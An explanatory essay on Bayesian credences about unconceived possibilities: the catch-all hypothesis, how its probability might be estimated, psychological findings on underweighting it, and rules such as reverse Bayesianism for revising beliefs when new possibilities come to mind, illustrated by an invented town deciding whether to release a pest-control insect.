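# Credences about unconceived possibilities: the catch-all hypothesis and awareness growth

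## Unawareness, the catch-all and the question of balance

In Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that represents degrees of belief as probabilities, a person is unaware of a possibility if she has not conceived of it, or has conceived of it only in crude outline. People often know that they are unaware of something. They cannot say what they have missed, but they can put all of it under one heading, "something I have not thought of", and ask how likely that is. The philosopher of science Abner Shimony called this heading the catch-all in 1970.

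Philosophers of science encountered unawareness as the problem of new theories, which is how a scientist's probabilities should make room for a theory that nobody had formulated before. Computer scientists and economists have built formal models of unawareness since the late 1980s, often to study games between players who have not all thought of the same things. More recently, unawareness has troubled people who want to do as much good as they can, because DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that it leaves them with no impartial grounds for preferring any action to any other. In each case, the question is what someone can reasonably believe about possibilities she has not conceived, and whether she can ever say that they favour one of her options.

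### Uncertainty and unawareness

A credence is a degree of belief, represented by a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow is uncertain, but she has both rain and no rain in mind and has divided her confidence between them. Unawareness differs from uncertainty. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, imagines Iggy, whose isolated tribe has met no outsiders for hundreds of years. Iggy has no view on whether the eastern grey kangaroo lives as far north as Cape York. A credence of 0.5 would misdescribe him. Elliott points out that suspended judgement would too, because people suspend judgement on a question after considering it, and Iggy lacks the concepts to consider this one.

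The economists Modica and Rustichini defined unawareness as not knowing something and not knowing that one does not know it. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) gives a counterexample, an overconfident investor who falsely believes that a firm is profitable. He does not know that it is profitable, because it isn't, and he does not know that he does not know, because he thinks he does. The definition therefore counts him as unaware of the firm's profitability, but he has a belief about it, whereas Iggy has never had the thought.

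What counts as unawareness depends on the purpose. Elliott reserves the word for people who lack the concepts they would need. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson use it more broadly because they study decisions. They count a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her current decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. In this sense, early industrialists were unaware of a global greenhouse effect, and someone choosing a career may be unaware of what the job would do to her health simply because it has not crossed her mind. De Canson, in *On Algebra Relativisation*, objects that what people happen to be thinking of changes easily, and that a theory of how they should decide ought to include everything they could articulate. For describing a decision, though, the broader usage seems right, because forgotten and inconceivable possibilities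 are both left out of the calculation, even if a checklist might bring back only the forgotten ones.

Coarse awareness lies between having a possibility clearly in mind and missing it altogether. A person with coarse awareness has the possibility in mind only as a broad category, without the details. In *AMA*, a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026, DiGiovanni described this as conceiving of crude groups of possible worlds, without enough detail to put precise values on them. The boundary is open to dispute. One of his examples of a missed consideration was that campaigns against eating beef may lead people to eat a much larger number of smaller animals instead. A questioner recalled reading about that problem in a 2007 post and thought that people had misjudged a known risk. DiGiovanni answered that many such cases are arguably coarse awareness, in which people knew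 in general that their efforts might backfire but gave the risk too little weight because they had not seen the specific pathway.

The distinction matters for what goes into the catch-all. A person has already conceived of a coarse possibility, so she can give it a credence, however hard she finds it to say how good or bad it would be. The catch-all covers the possibilities that have never occurred to her, which have no credences of their own.

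According to DiGiovanni, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill hold that unawareness is no more of a challenge to expected value than ordinary uncertainty is, since in both cases a person lacks information about the consequences and can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni replies that an unaware person, unlike an uncertain one, cannot specify the outcomes she is trading against one another. She could still write down numbers, but the two sides disagree about what those numbers would be based on.

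### The town and the insect

In an invented example, a town has a pest in its crops. It can release an insect that may control the pest (option A) or leave the insect in its cage (option B). The town has thought of two hypotheses, which make up its awareness set, the set of everything it has conceived. Its credence is 0.5 that the insect would control the pest, with the effects the town has foreseen, and 0.3 that the insect would change nothing. The remaining 0.2 goes to the catch-all, the hypothesis that the truth lies outside the awareness set.

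The town has found ten considerations, meaning conceived possibilities that favour one option over the other. Eight favour release, including a bigger harvest and less spraying. Two count against it, one of which is that birds that eat the pest would go hungry.

The case follows an example in Steele and Stefánsson's book that is based on real events. In the 1920s Australia released a moth to control the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and the moth eradicated it. Some other imported pest controls ended badly. The conservationist in the book asks only whether the moth will eat the cactus, and never considers that it might eat native plants and become a pest itself. The town has not considered this possibility for its insect either.

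The town can know that there might be something it is unaware of, which may help make sense of a credence in the catch-all. It cannot know that it is unaware of any particular possibility, since it would need to have that possibility in mind. Schipper (2022) shows formally, in *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness*, that the two are compatible. In his example, a German hears an Inuit say that "muruaneq" fell today. The German has no idea that the word refers to a kind of soft, deep snow, but he can tell that there is something he does not grasp.

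Credences in a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to 1. If the town left out the catch-all and kept the same ratio between its other two hypotheses, it would have to hold credences of 0.625 and 0.375, and would then be certain that one of the two hypotheses was true. De Canson points out that an agent in this position ought to bet her life on the list, which is absurd when she has only failed to think of another possibility.

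Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can conceptualise *all* the other ways the world might be. They prefer a more modest catch-all, which covers the possibilities a person suspects she has left out. She has this catch-all only if she has that suspicion. De Canson replies that people hold credences of the supposedly impossible kind all the time. For example, a newcomer to cinema may well think that a film belongs to some genre she has never heard of. The town suspects that it has missed something, so its credence of 0.2 makes sense on either account.

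### When a new possibility turns up

Suppose the town tries the insect in a fenced field and sees that it does have some effect. That rules out the hypothesis that nothing would change. Bayesians have a standard rule for such news, called conditionalisation. It uses conditional credence, which is the credence a person has in a hypothesis H on the supposition that some proposition E is true. After learning E, she should adopt her old conditional credence as her new credence:

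P_new(H) = P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above 0.

Here E is "the insect has some effect", with a credence of 0.7. The credence that the insect controls the pest as foreseen rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and the credence in the catch-all rises from 0.2 to about 0.29. The update is the same whether or not the town had planned the trial. Steele and Stefánsson note that a person can conditionalise on a complete surprise, as long as she already had a credence in what she learns.

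Now suppose that someone sees one of the insects land on a native shrub, and it occurs to her for the first time that they might feed on native plants. Coming to conceive of a new possibility in this way is called awareness growth. To apply the formula, the town would need its old credence that the insects feed on native plants, and its old credence in that hypothesis combined with each of the others. It has none of these credences, not even credences of zero, because a credence of zero is an opinion and the town had no opinion. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson 2024) divides a person's state of belief into an awareness component, the propositions she entertains, and a credal component, her confidence in each of them. Conditionalisation is a rule for changing the credal component while the awareness component stays the same.

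The catch-all helps with part of this, because the town can treat the new possibility as a piece of the 0.2 it had set aside. De Canson argues that this is the right way to picture awareness growth. But the old credences do not determine how big the piece should be, and philosophers and economists disagree about which further rules, if any, apply.

### The question of balance

To choose between its options the town compares their expected values. The expected value of an option is a weighted sum: take the value the option would have under each hypothesis, multiply it by the credence in that hypothesis, and add up the results. Say that release comes out 10 units better than no release if the insect controls the pest as foreseen, a figure that already takes in the ten considerations, and that the two options are level if nothing changes. Let d stand for the average advantage of release if the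 catch-all is true. Assume too, as Steele and Stefánsson do for the moth, that the credences are the same whichever option the town takes. Then

EV(A) − EV(B) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × d = 5 + 0.2d.

The last term, 0.2d, is the net contribution of the catch-all, meaning the difference that unconceived possibilities make to the comparison. It depends on how probable the catch-all is, which option its contents favour, if either (the sign of d), and how strongly they favour it.

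Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If d is zero, the net contribution of the catch-all is zero, however probable it is. If d is −30, the catch-all takes 6 units away from release, which leaves release 1 unit behind, so the town should keep the insect caged. Even if the credence in the catch-all is only 0.02, with the rest divided in the same proportions as before, the town should keep the insect caged once d falls below about −306. Counting considerations does not give the size of d either, since one heavy consideration can outweigh eight light ones, whether they are conceived or unconceived.

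The town may also feel that no single figure for d is right. An imprecise credence, which is a set of probability distributions instead of one, then describes its state of mind better. If the distributions in the set all give the catch-all 0.2 but put d anywhere from −30 to 30, the advantage of release runs from −1 to 11, and the town cannot tell whether it is positive. Settling that would require some way to narrow the range of d.

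Suppose a councillor believes that d is negative, and her colleagues ask for an example. She answers that the insect might feed on native plants. If no equally weighty possibility offsets it, she has named an asymmetric hypothesis, a specific possibility that favours one option. But naming it moves it into the awareness set, where the town weighs it alongside the ten existing considerations. Her colleagues can accept it and ask again about what remains in the catch-all, and she can never give an example that stays there. Requiring one would therefore rule out every view of d except zero, whatever evidence she had. Yet if the town requires no justification at all, anyone can claim that unconceived possibilities favour the option they already wanted.

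She might instead offer an asymmetric reason, which is a reason to expect the unconceived possibilities to be unbalanced without having to identify any of them. For example, the firm that breeds the insect may have drawn up the list of ten considerations, which would give the town reason to wonder what the firm left off.

In the *AMA*, a forum user asked DiGiovanni a version of this question on behalf of the AI model Claude. He found it very plausible that a person who does not treat a set of hypotheses as exactly symmetric must think them asymmetric in some respect, but he denied that she must be explicitly aware of an asymmetric pair of hypotheses in the set. He also denies that ignorance of the direction is enough to make d exactly zero, so on his view her colleagues have something to justify too.

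General knowledge can bear on a catch-all. De Canson describes a person who has been given a book but hasn't opened it, and who has heard of novels and poetry collections but not of short stories. If the giver is known to love experimental literature, the person can reasonably expect the book to be neither a novel nor poetry, without being able to say what else it might be. That is a reason to think the catch-all is probable, but the councillor needs a reason that bears on its direction. Her doubts about the firm's list might show only that the town should not assume d is zero, without showing whether it is positive or negative.

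## How probable the unconceived should be

The town in the example gave its catch-all a credence of 0.2 without explaining how it chose that figure. Statisticians argued about such figures in a 1962 discussion, which appears in Barnard (2015), *The “catch-all” factor*. George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to 1 only if someone has listed every hypothesis that might explain the data, and he thought nobody ever could. Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, replied that anyone can complete the list by adding a catch-all, "something else". He said its probability might be poorly defined but was usually very small. Dennis Lindley, who agreed with Savage, wrote it as ε, the letter mathematicians use for tiny quantities. Barnard replied that the choice of letter had "an emotional significance" and that ε could be anything up to 1.

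Shimony took up the idea eight years later. According to Wenmackers and Romeijn's *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016), he suggested assigning numerical probabilities to the hypotheses that scientists have formulated but not to the catch-all. If the town did the same, it could not calculate its catch-all's net contribution, so it matters whether the argument against assigning a number is good.

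### The prior and the likelihood

Bayes' theorem is a way of calculating the conditional credences that conditionalisation calls for. If a person has formulated the hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ, and C stands for the catch-all, her credence in H₁ after evidence E should be

P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁)P(H₁) / [P(E | H₁)P(H₁) + … + P(E | Hₙ)P(Hₙ) + P(E | C)P(C)].

Both standard objections concern the last term. Critics say that any value for P(C), the catch-all's prior, is arbitrary. This is the credence she gives the catch-all before seeing the evidence. The second objection concerns the likelihood P(E | C), which is how strongly she should expect the evidence if the catch-all is true. Barnard asked Savage how probable it is that a penny comes up heads given "something else". The answer depends on the penny's bias, which "something else" doesn't specify.

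Suppose the town puts the insect in a fenced field, and the pest's numbers halve within a month. Say that this had a probability of 0.6 if the insect controls the pest as foreseen, and 0.1 if the insect changes nothing, since bad weather could have had the same effect. With x for the likelihood under the catch-all, the town's credence that the insect controls the pest becomes

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2x) = 0.3 / (0.33 + 0.2x).

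If x is 0, this credence rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. If x is 1, it rises only to about 0.57, and the credence in the catch-all rises from 0.2 to about 0.38. The town has no obvious way to choose x.

The objection to assigning the catch-all a prior also rests on our not knowing which theories it contains. Before testing a new theory, a scientist can judge how simple it is and how much it would explain, but only if she knows what the theory is. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, compares the catch-all to a container of names. Nobody knows how big the container is or how many names are in it, and even someone who read the names would not know which theories they stood for.

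The philosopher Patrick Maher tried to get round this in 1995. He observed that people do have opinions about theories they have never seen. A physicist can think it unlikely that the next theory in her field will be simpler than the existing ones, and she can prefer to win a dollar if that theory is false rather than if it is true. Romanovskiy grants this, but doubts that anyone has a view about the seventh theory from now, and thinks that a person might steadily refuse all bets on it. The physicist can safely refuse, but the town has to either release the insect or keep it caged, and either choice is a sort of bet.

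The likelihood of the evidence under the catch-all can sometimes be worked out, although the philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Romanovskiy quotes, thought it utterly intractable. In an example of Sherrilyn Roush's, the only explicit hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant, so the catch-all is that she is not, and the likelihood of a positive test under the catch-all is the test's false positive rate. Romanovskiy contrasts this with the Standard Model of particle physics, where nobody can work out how probable a rare particle decay would be if the model were false in some way that no one has thought of. One could average the likelihoods under the known theories, but a new theory can change that average a lot. Under special relativity, for example, it is certain that the speed of light in a vacuum is the same for all observers in uniform motion. There is no reason to trust the average from before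 that theory arrived over the average from after.

De Canson thinks the critics confuse not knowing what a hypothesis is with knowing nothing about it. Suppose a physicist tells a layperson that supersymmetry and quantum gravity are candidates for a fundamental theory, and that there may be others. The layperson understands "supersymmetry" no better than "something else", yet nobody would call supersymmetry a catch-all. De Canson adds that a catch-all can be easier to judge than a named hypothesis. The person with the unopened book may have a good idea how likely it is to be something other than a novel or poetry, but very little idea how likely it is to be a novel. If Bayesians refused to work with any proposition whose probability is hard to estimate, they would also have to drop many of the ordinary hypotheses they study.

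It seems right that evidence can bear on the catch-all, as it can on other propositions. But in each of de Canson's cases, particular knowledge supports the credence, such as knowledge of the giver's taste in books, and someone without such knowledge can't get a number from the argument.

### Leaving the number out

In the fenced-field trial, the town's credence that the insect controls the pest ends up ten times its credence that the insect changes nothing, whatever x is. The term containing x is in the denominator of both credences, so it cancels when the town divides one by the other. Wenmackers and Romeijn build their "open-minded Bayesianism" on this. In one version, they use symbols for the catch-all's prior and likelihood and never assign them numbers. In another, they say nothing about the catch-all and make every credence conditional on one of the formulated hypotheses being true.

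Lindley had defended the conditional approach in 1962. He said that a Bayesian's result holds among the hypotheses that people have suggested, and that if someone has a brilliant new idea tomorrow, "well of course we bring it in". Barnard answered that two such results may not be comparable. Suppose we have a credence of one third that one penny is unbiased, and the same credence for another penny, but given a different list of alternatives. The two credences might not justify the same action. The statistician Egon Pearson suggested that Bayesians know at the start that their probabilities are conditional, but forget it when they reach the answer.

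Wenmackers and Romeijn give an example of a hypothesis someone might overlook. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and checks each with a test strip for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five strips come out positive. The probability of this result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is careful, and 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003, if it is careless. If the inspector began with equal credences in the two, she should now think carelessness more than three million times as probable as care. Then it occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated, in which case five positives were certain. If she gives this hypothesis the same prior as carelessness, it is now 3,125 times as probable as carelessness.

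So a hypothesis can have a ratio of three million to one in its favour and still be almost certainly false. Romanovskiy complains more generally that someone who has only the ratios cannot say that the best-supported hypothesis is even somewhat plausible. The inspector did have a warning, though, because both of her hypotheses had made the evidence very improbable.

Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, work out when such a warning matters. Bayesians who write about the history of science often assume that they can ignore unknown theories if the priors of the known ones add up to nearly 1. Fitelson and Thomason show that this is safe only if the person is certain that no unknown theory would explain the evidence, or if at least one known theory gives the evidence a reasonably high likelihood. In their example, a person starts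 with a credence of 0.999999 that the Earth is roughly a sphere resting on nothing, but every photograph from space then shows a body with four corners. Suppose the idea that the Earth is a tetrahedron had a prior of one in ten million, so low that nobody had mentioned it. The credence in a sphere should fall to about 0.001, but someone who left the tetrahedron out of the calculation would keep it at about 0.99999.

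The inspector's case shows how this undermines Savage's assurance that a very small catch-all is harmless. Suppose she had given "something else" a credence of only 0.001, split the rest evenly among the hypotheses on her list, and put the likelihood of five positives under the catch-all at one half. After the tests, her credence in the catch-all would be about 0.76. Even without an exact likelihood, if every hypothesis on the list has made the evidence very improbable, she has a reason to look for another one, and some reason to raise her credence that there is one.

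The symbolic version has a further problem. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) ask what it means for the catch-all's prior to have no value, rather than an unknown one. If there is no fact about whether the prior is below 0.1, for example, it cannot limit how much credence a new hypothesis may take from the catch-all. They show that without suitable limits, a Bayesian who keeps accepting new hypotheses may never settle on the true one, even after someone has proposed it, because a stream of false hypotheses tailored to the past data can keep distracting her. Part of their remedy is to limit the priors of new hypotheses.

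A definite prior has its own drawback, which the philosopher of science John Earman pointed out in 1992. If each new theory takes its initial credence from the catch-all, less and less is left for later theories. Suppose the town gives each new hypothesis half of what remains of its 0.2. The first gets 0.1, and the tenth gets about 0.0002. Romanovskiy replies that strong evidence can still make a late hypothesis more probable than its older rivals, as the tetrahedron example shows. Still, how fast the catch-all should shrink as hypotheses leave it depends on how much is left to find, which one can sometimes estimate.

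### Estimates from a record

Suppose the town obtains records of 100 earlier releases of imported insects and sorts the outcomes into kinds, and 12 of the kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next release will have a new kind of outcome is then 12/100. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

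The estimate works because, if the 100 records are shuffled, any of them is equally likely to come last. The last record was new when it came up only if its kind appears nowhere among the other 99. This is true of 12 records, so the chance that the last one was new is 12 in 100. If the next release is like the earlier ones, its chance of being new should be about the same. The estimate is rough. Herbert Robbins (1968), in *Estimating the Total Probability of the Unobserved Outcomes of an Experiment*, proved a bound on the error of such estimates, and for 100 observations it allows a typical error of up to 0.1. The estimate also depends on how finely the town sorts the outcomes. If it describes them in such detail that no two are alike, all 100 kinds appear once and the estimate is 1.

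A different method estimates how many items are missing from a list. Two ecologists separately list the ways the insect might affect the district. The first lists 30 and the second 20, and 12 items appear on both lists. The second ecologist has thought of 12 of the first one's 30 items, or 40%. If she has also thought of 40% of all the possible effects, her 20 items are 40% of the total, so the total is 50. Together they have listed 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 effects, which leaves 50 − 38 = 12 on neither list. Biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

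The twelve from Good–Turing is a probability, while the twelve from the two lists is a number of missing effects. The town can't turn 12 missing effects out of 50 into a credence without knowing how probable the missing ones are. They may well be less probable than the rest, if people think of likely effects first.

The calculation also assumes that the ecologists' lists are independent and that every effect has an equal chance of appearing on a given list. But two people who have read the same textbook tend to think of the same things. If that had raised the overlap from 12 to 15, the estimated total would have been 30 × 20 / 15 = 40, with only 5 missing, and the lists would have looked more complete than they were. If there were another 100 effects that neither ecologist could have thought of, because they lack the concepts, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 12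 missing effects.

Both methods leave open the more basic question of how anyone can assign probabilities in advance to kinds she cannot name. Sandy Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, answers it by having the observer assign probabilities to ways of grouping the observations rather than to named kinds. One grouping, for example, treats the first and third observations as the same kind and the second as different. The observer can assign these probabilities without knowing what any of the kinds will be. Zabell assumes that the order of the observations makes no difference, so the probability of a grouping depends only on how many groups there are of each size.

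An urn shows how the simplest rule of this type works. It starts with one black ball, to which the observer gives a weight θ, and every coloured ball has a weight of 1. She draws balls with chances in proportion to their weights. When she draws the black ball, she returns it together with a ball of a colour not yet in the urn. When she draws a coloured ball, she returns it with another of the same colour. After N draws, the chance that the next one introduces a new colour is

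θ / (N + θ).

With θ = 1, the chance of a new colour after 100 draws is about 0.01. For the chance to be 0.12, θ has to be about 13.6. The chance falls as observations accumulate but never reaches zero, which is attractive for a catch-all. But the rule doesn't supply θ. The observer has to choose it or estimate it from the number of colours seen so far, so some of the arbitrariness of the prior returns.

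These methods may be reasonable for releases of insects, provided that the next release resembles the earlier ones. Their assumptions look much worse for ideas. The order in which ideas appear matters, because people tend to have the obvious ones first and because some only become thinkable after others. Nobody could have proposed a theory of genes that depended on the structure of DNA before chemists had some notion of DNA. Scientists also look for new theories on purpose, and look harder when the old ones are failing, whereas a biologist collecting beetles comes across common species again and again and rare ones now and then. And scientists rarely record how often someone has thought of an old theory again. A count of theories that have appeared only once would therefore mean very little.

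### Past theories and failed searches

The history of science may still be informative, even if it isn't a random sample. Shimony wanted every seriously proposed hypothesis to have a prior high enough to give it a chance of acceptance, which he called the tempering condition. In *Vindication*, he answers an objection from the philosopher Paul Teller, who held that it is a question of fact whether serious proposals are more likely to include something close to the truth than all the hypotheses nobody has seriously proposed. Teller expected the history of the search for knowledge to settle the question in favour of serious proposals. Shimony agreed that experience was relevant, but thought Teller could reach his conclusion only by enormous extrapolation. His own defence was partly practical. He argued that people who refuse to favour serious proposals are in effect sceptical that human beings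 can make good guesses, and that they gain nothing by it.

Kyle Stanford (2006), in *Exceeding Our Grasp*, extrapolates from the history of science and reaches a much gloomier view. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their successors later adopted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories about as well as the accepted ones. Charles Darwin, for example, thought that the parts of the body shed particles which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On Stanford's reading, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too. His argument differs from the older "pessimistic induction" because it starts from what scientists failed to think of, rather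 than from the many successful theories that turned out to be false.

This is a reason for a high credence in the catch-all, and Romanovskiy accepts it for high-level theories, such as theories of what matter fundamentally is. It applies less well to narrower questions. Historians of medicine disagree about whether syphilis already existed in fifteenth-century Europe, came from the Americas, or evolved from an ancestor that came from the Americas. Stanford's cases provide little evidence about whether some fourth hypothesis is true instead. Romanovskiy concludes only that the history of high-level theories gives no definite probability for the catch-all in such cases, not that the catch-all is improbable.

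The sample may also be out of date. Ludwig Fahrbach (2011), in *How the Growth of Science Ends Theory Change*, observes that at least 80% of all scientific work has been done since 1950 and argues that the most successful theories have been stable in that time. He was attacking the pessimistic induction, but his figure also weakens an argument whose cases come mostly from the nineteenth century. However, we might also see sixty years without a revolution if an alternative were very hard to think of.

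Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger (2015) argue in *The No Alternatives Argument* that scientists' failure to find an alternative to a theory can support that theory. They had in mind theories such as string theory, which physicists have trusted for years without a decisive experiment, partly because they have found no adequate alternative. The argument treats the number of adequate alternatives as unknown. If there are few, a search for one is more likely to fail, and the existing theory is more likely to be right. A failed search therefore raises the credence that there are few alternatives, and so the credence in the theory. The proof assumes that the failed search affects credence in the theory only through the number of alternatives, and that this number is independent of how difficult the problem is. A failed search would not change the credence of someone who was already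 certain that there are infinitely many alternatives.

How much a scientist learns from an empty search for alternatives depends on how good the search was. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that alternatives are few or many. Her credence in the existing theory is 0.8 if they are few and 0.2 if they are many, so overall it is 0.5, and the catch-all gets the other 0.5. Suppose also that a search would come up empty with probability 0.9 if alternatives were few and 0.1 if they were many. After an empty search, her credence that they are few is 0.9, and her credence in the theory is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the catch-all drops to 0.26. But if the problem is so hard that the search had a 0.6 chance of coming up empty even with many alternatives, her credence in the theory rises only to 0.56, and the catch-all drops only to 0.44.

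Stanford's cases are evidence about that 0.6, because in each of them able people worked on a problem for years without thinking of alternatives that existed. The two arguments are therefore less opposed than they seem. Someone who accepts Stanford's history should still let a failed search lower her credence in the catch-all, though not by much. Likewise, if the town asks three experts for dangers it has overlooked and they find none, that is some evidence that there are none, and it is stronger evidence if these experts have a record of spotting dangers that others had missed.

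### How people judge what has been left out

People who have no record to go on usually rely on judgement, which the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied in *Fault Trees* (1978). They showed people a branching diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh for all other problems. The participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged under each branch, and on average gave the seventh 7.8.

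Other participants saw the diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The first group had put 39 out of 100 failures under those branches, so the figure for all other problems should have risen to 46.8, but it rose only to 14.0. When the battery, fuel and engine branches were missing instead, it should have risen to 61.1 but rose only to 22.7. Experienced mechanics also allowed too little for what was missing.

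Later work suggested two explanations besides the natural one, forgetting. Edward Hirt and John Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, argued that participants may have counted some of the missing causes under the remaining branches, since a wiring fault, for instance, could plausibly belong to several. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people tend to start by dividing the probability evenly among the categories in front of them and then adjust too little. With four branches, an even division gives the last one 25, and adjusting too little from there would keep it well below 46.8 or 61.1 even if participants remembered every missing cause. If Fox and Clemen are right, the town may have arrived at 0.2 partly because it had three hypotheses to divide its credence among.

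Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account, in which people judge the probability of descriptions and not of the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, s, which depends on the evidence that comes to mind when someone reads it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Naming some of the cases a description covers ("unpacking" it) usually brings more evidence to mind and so increases the description's support. In one study, students put the probability that a person's death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Others judged the components separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%.

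Donald Redelmeier and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same with an option very close to a catch-all. Doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain. One group saw two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" a probability of 50% on average. The other group also saw three more diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The two figures should have been equal, because "none of the above" on the shorter list already covered the three extra diagnoses.

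Unpacking does not always raise the probability estimate. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, found that naming typical cases did not increase people's estimates, and that naming unusual ones reduced them. People who read about "disease" already think of the common diseases, and a list of rare ones draws their attention away from these. So a person who tries to correct her estimate for the catch-all by thinking of a few unusual examples may lower it instead.

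These experiments suggest that a catch-all credence that someone has guessed is more likely to be too low than too high. They don't supply a correction factor. Judging by the first group's estimates, the right answers in the car experiment were about three times the answers people gave, while for the doctors the factor was about 1.4. Most of the missing causes were also familiar to the participants, who could have recalled them with a reminder. No one can run the same experiment with possibilities that nobody has conceived, since the researchers would have to include them in the full diagram. People probably neglect those possibilities at least as much, but that is an extrapolation.

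### Probability without direction

Suppose all this persuades the town to double its credence in the catch-all to 0.4 and to reduce the other two in proportion, to 0.375 and 0.225. The expected advantage of releasing the insect was 5 + 0.2d, where d is the average advantage if the catch-all is true. It is now 0.375 × 10 + 0.4d, or 3.75 + 0.4d, so d matters more, whether it is positive or negative. If d is 10, the expected advantage rises from 7 to 7.75. If d is −10, it falls from 3 to −0.25, and the town should keep the insect caged.

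None of the methods above shows whether the unconceived outcomes would be good or bad. The two ecologists' lists would give an estimate of 12 missing effects in either case, and the Good–Turing figure would be 0.12 whether the 12 one-off outcomes had all been disasters or all been windfalls. A failed search for alternatives to a theory lowers the probability of the catch-all but doesn't show what those alternatives would have implied. One could argue from the known outcomes to the unknown ones, as DiGiovanni does from past reversals, but that further inference needs its own defence.

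## How credences change when a new possibility is conceived

Once the town thinks of the possibility that its insects might feed on native plants, it has to assign a credence to this new hypothesis, and doing so may change the credences it already had.

Philosophers usually distinguish two kinds of awareness growth. A person refines her possibilities when she splits one into more specific ones, as the town would if it realised that the insect might control the pest within a season or only after several years. She expands them when she adds one that is not covered by anything on her list, as the town does when it thinks of native plants. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* describes a filmgoer who expects tonight's film to be in French or German, and to be a thriller or a comedy. If she realises that the language might be easy or hard to follow, each of her four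 possibilities splits in two. If she realises that the film might be a drama, she adds a genre that was missing from her list.

### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for both kinds of growth in 2013, which they named reverse Bayesianism. Suppose A and B are incompatible possibilities that a person had already conceived, and she gave each a credence above 0. Then

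P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B).

If the filmgoer thought the film was twice as likely to be German as French, she should still think so after it occurs to her that it might be a drama. When a person conditionalises, she rules out some possibilities and keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the rest. This rule is called reverse Bayesianism because it preserves those ratios when possibilities are added instead.

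In Steele and Stefánsson's formulation, the rule covers only basic propositions, meaning ones without "not", "and" or "or". Suppose the filmgoer had a credence of 0.5 that the film was a thriller and 0.5 that it was not. If the rule also covered negations, the ratio of these credences could not change, and since they always add up to 1, both would have to stay at 0.5. The credence in a comedy would also have to stay at 0.5, which would leave none for a drama.

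The town can apply the rule with or without a catch-all. Its first hypothesis was that the insect controls the pest and has only the effects the town had foreseen. Damage to native species is therefore incompatible with that hypothesis, as it is with the hypothesis that nothing changes. Suppose the town gives the new hypothesis a credence of 0.05.

| | Controls the pest as foreseen | Changes nothing | Attacks native species | Catch-all |
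|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a catch-all, before | 0.5 | 0.3 | – | 0.2 |
| With a catch-all, after | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Without one, before | 0.625 | 0.375 | – | – |
| Without one, after | 0.594 | 0.356 | 0.05 | – |

With a catch-all, the new possibility's credence of 0.05 comes out of the catch-all's 0.2, and the other credences don't change. Without one, the 0.05 has to come from the two old credences, so each shrinks by 5%. The ratio between them stays 5 to 3 in both cases.

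Karni and Vierø's rule doesn't require the town to leave 0.5 and 0.3 unchanged. Schipper (2025) makes this point about a similar example with coloured balls in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*. The rule would also let the town lower them to 0.4 and 0.24 and divide the remaining 0.36 between native species and the catch-all. If the town does keep its old credences, the new hypothesis can get at most the 0.2 reserved for the catch-all, a limit that doesn't apply to a town without a catch-all.

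Wenmackers and Romeijn's two versions of open-minded Bayesianism match the two halves of the table. In the version with a symbol for the catch-all, a new hypothesis takes an unspecified part of the catch-all's probability. In the conditional version, the fall from 0.625 to 0.594 need not be a loss of confidence, because the town's credence was 0.625 on the supposition that one of two hypotheses was true and is 0.594 on the supposition that one of three is. The fall would be a loss of confidence if the town's credence of 0.625 had not depended on such a supposition.

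The rule doesn't require the new hypothesis to get a credence of 0.05. The town could also follow the rule with a credence of 0.1, and the difference can change which option is better. Suppose damage to native species would make release 60 units worse than no release. Before the town considered its catch-all, release had a 5-unit advantage. A credence of 0.05 in the new hypothesis reduces that advantage by 3 units, so release stays ahead by 2. A credence of 0.1 reduces it by 6, so release falls behind by 1.

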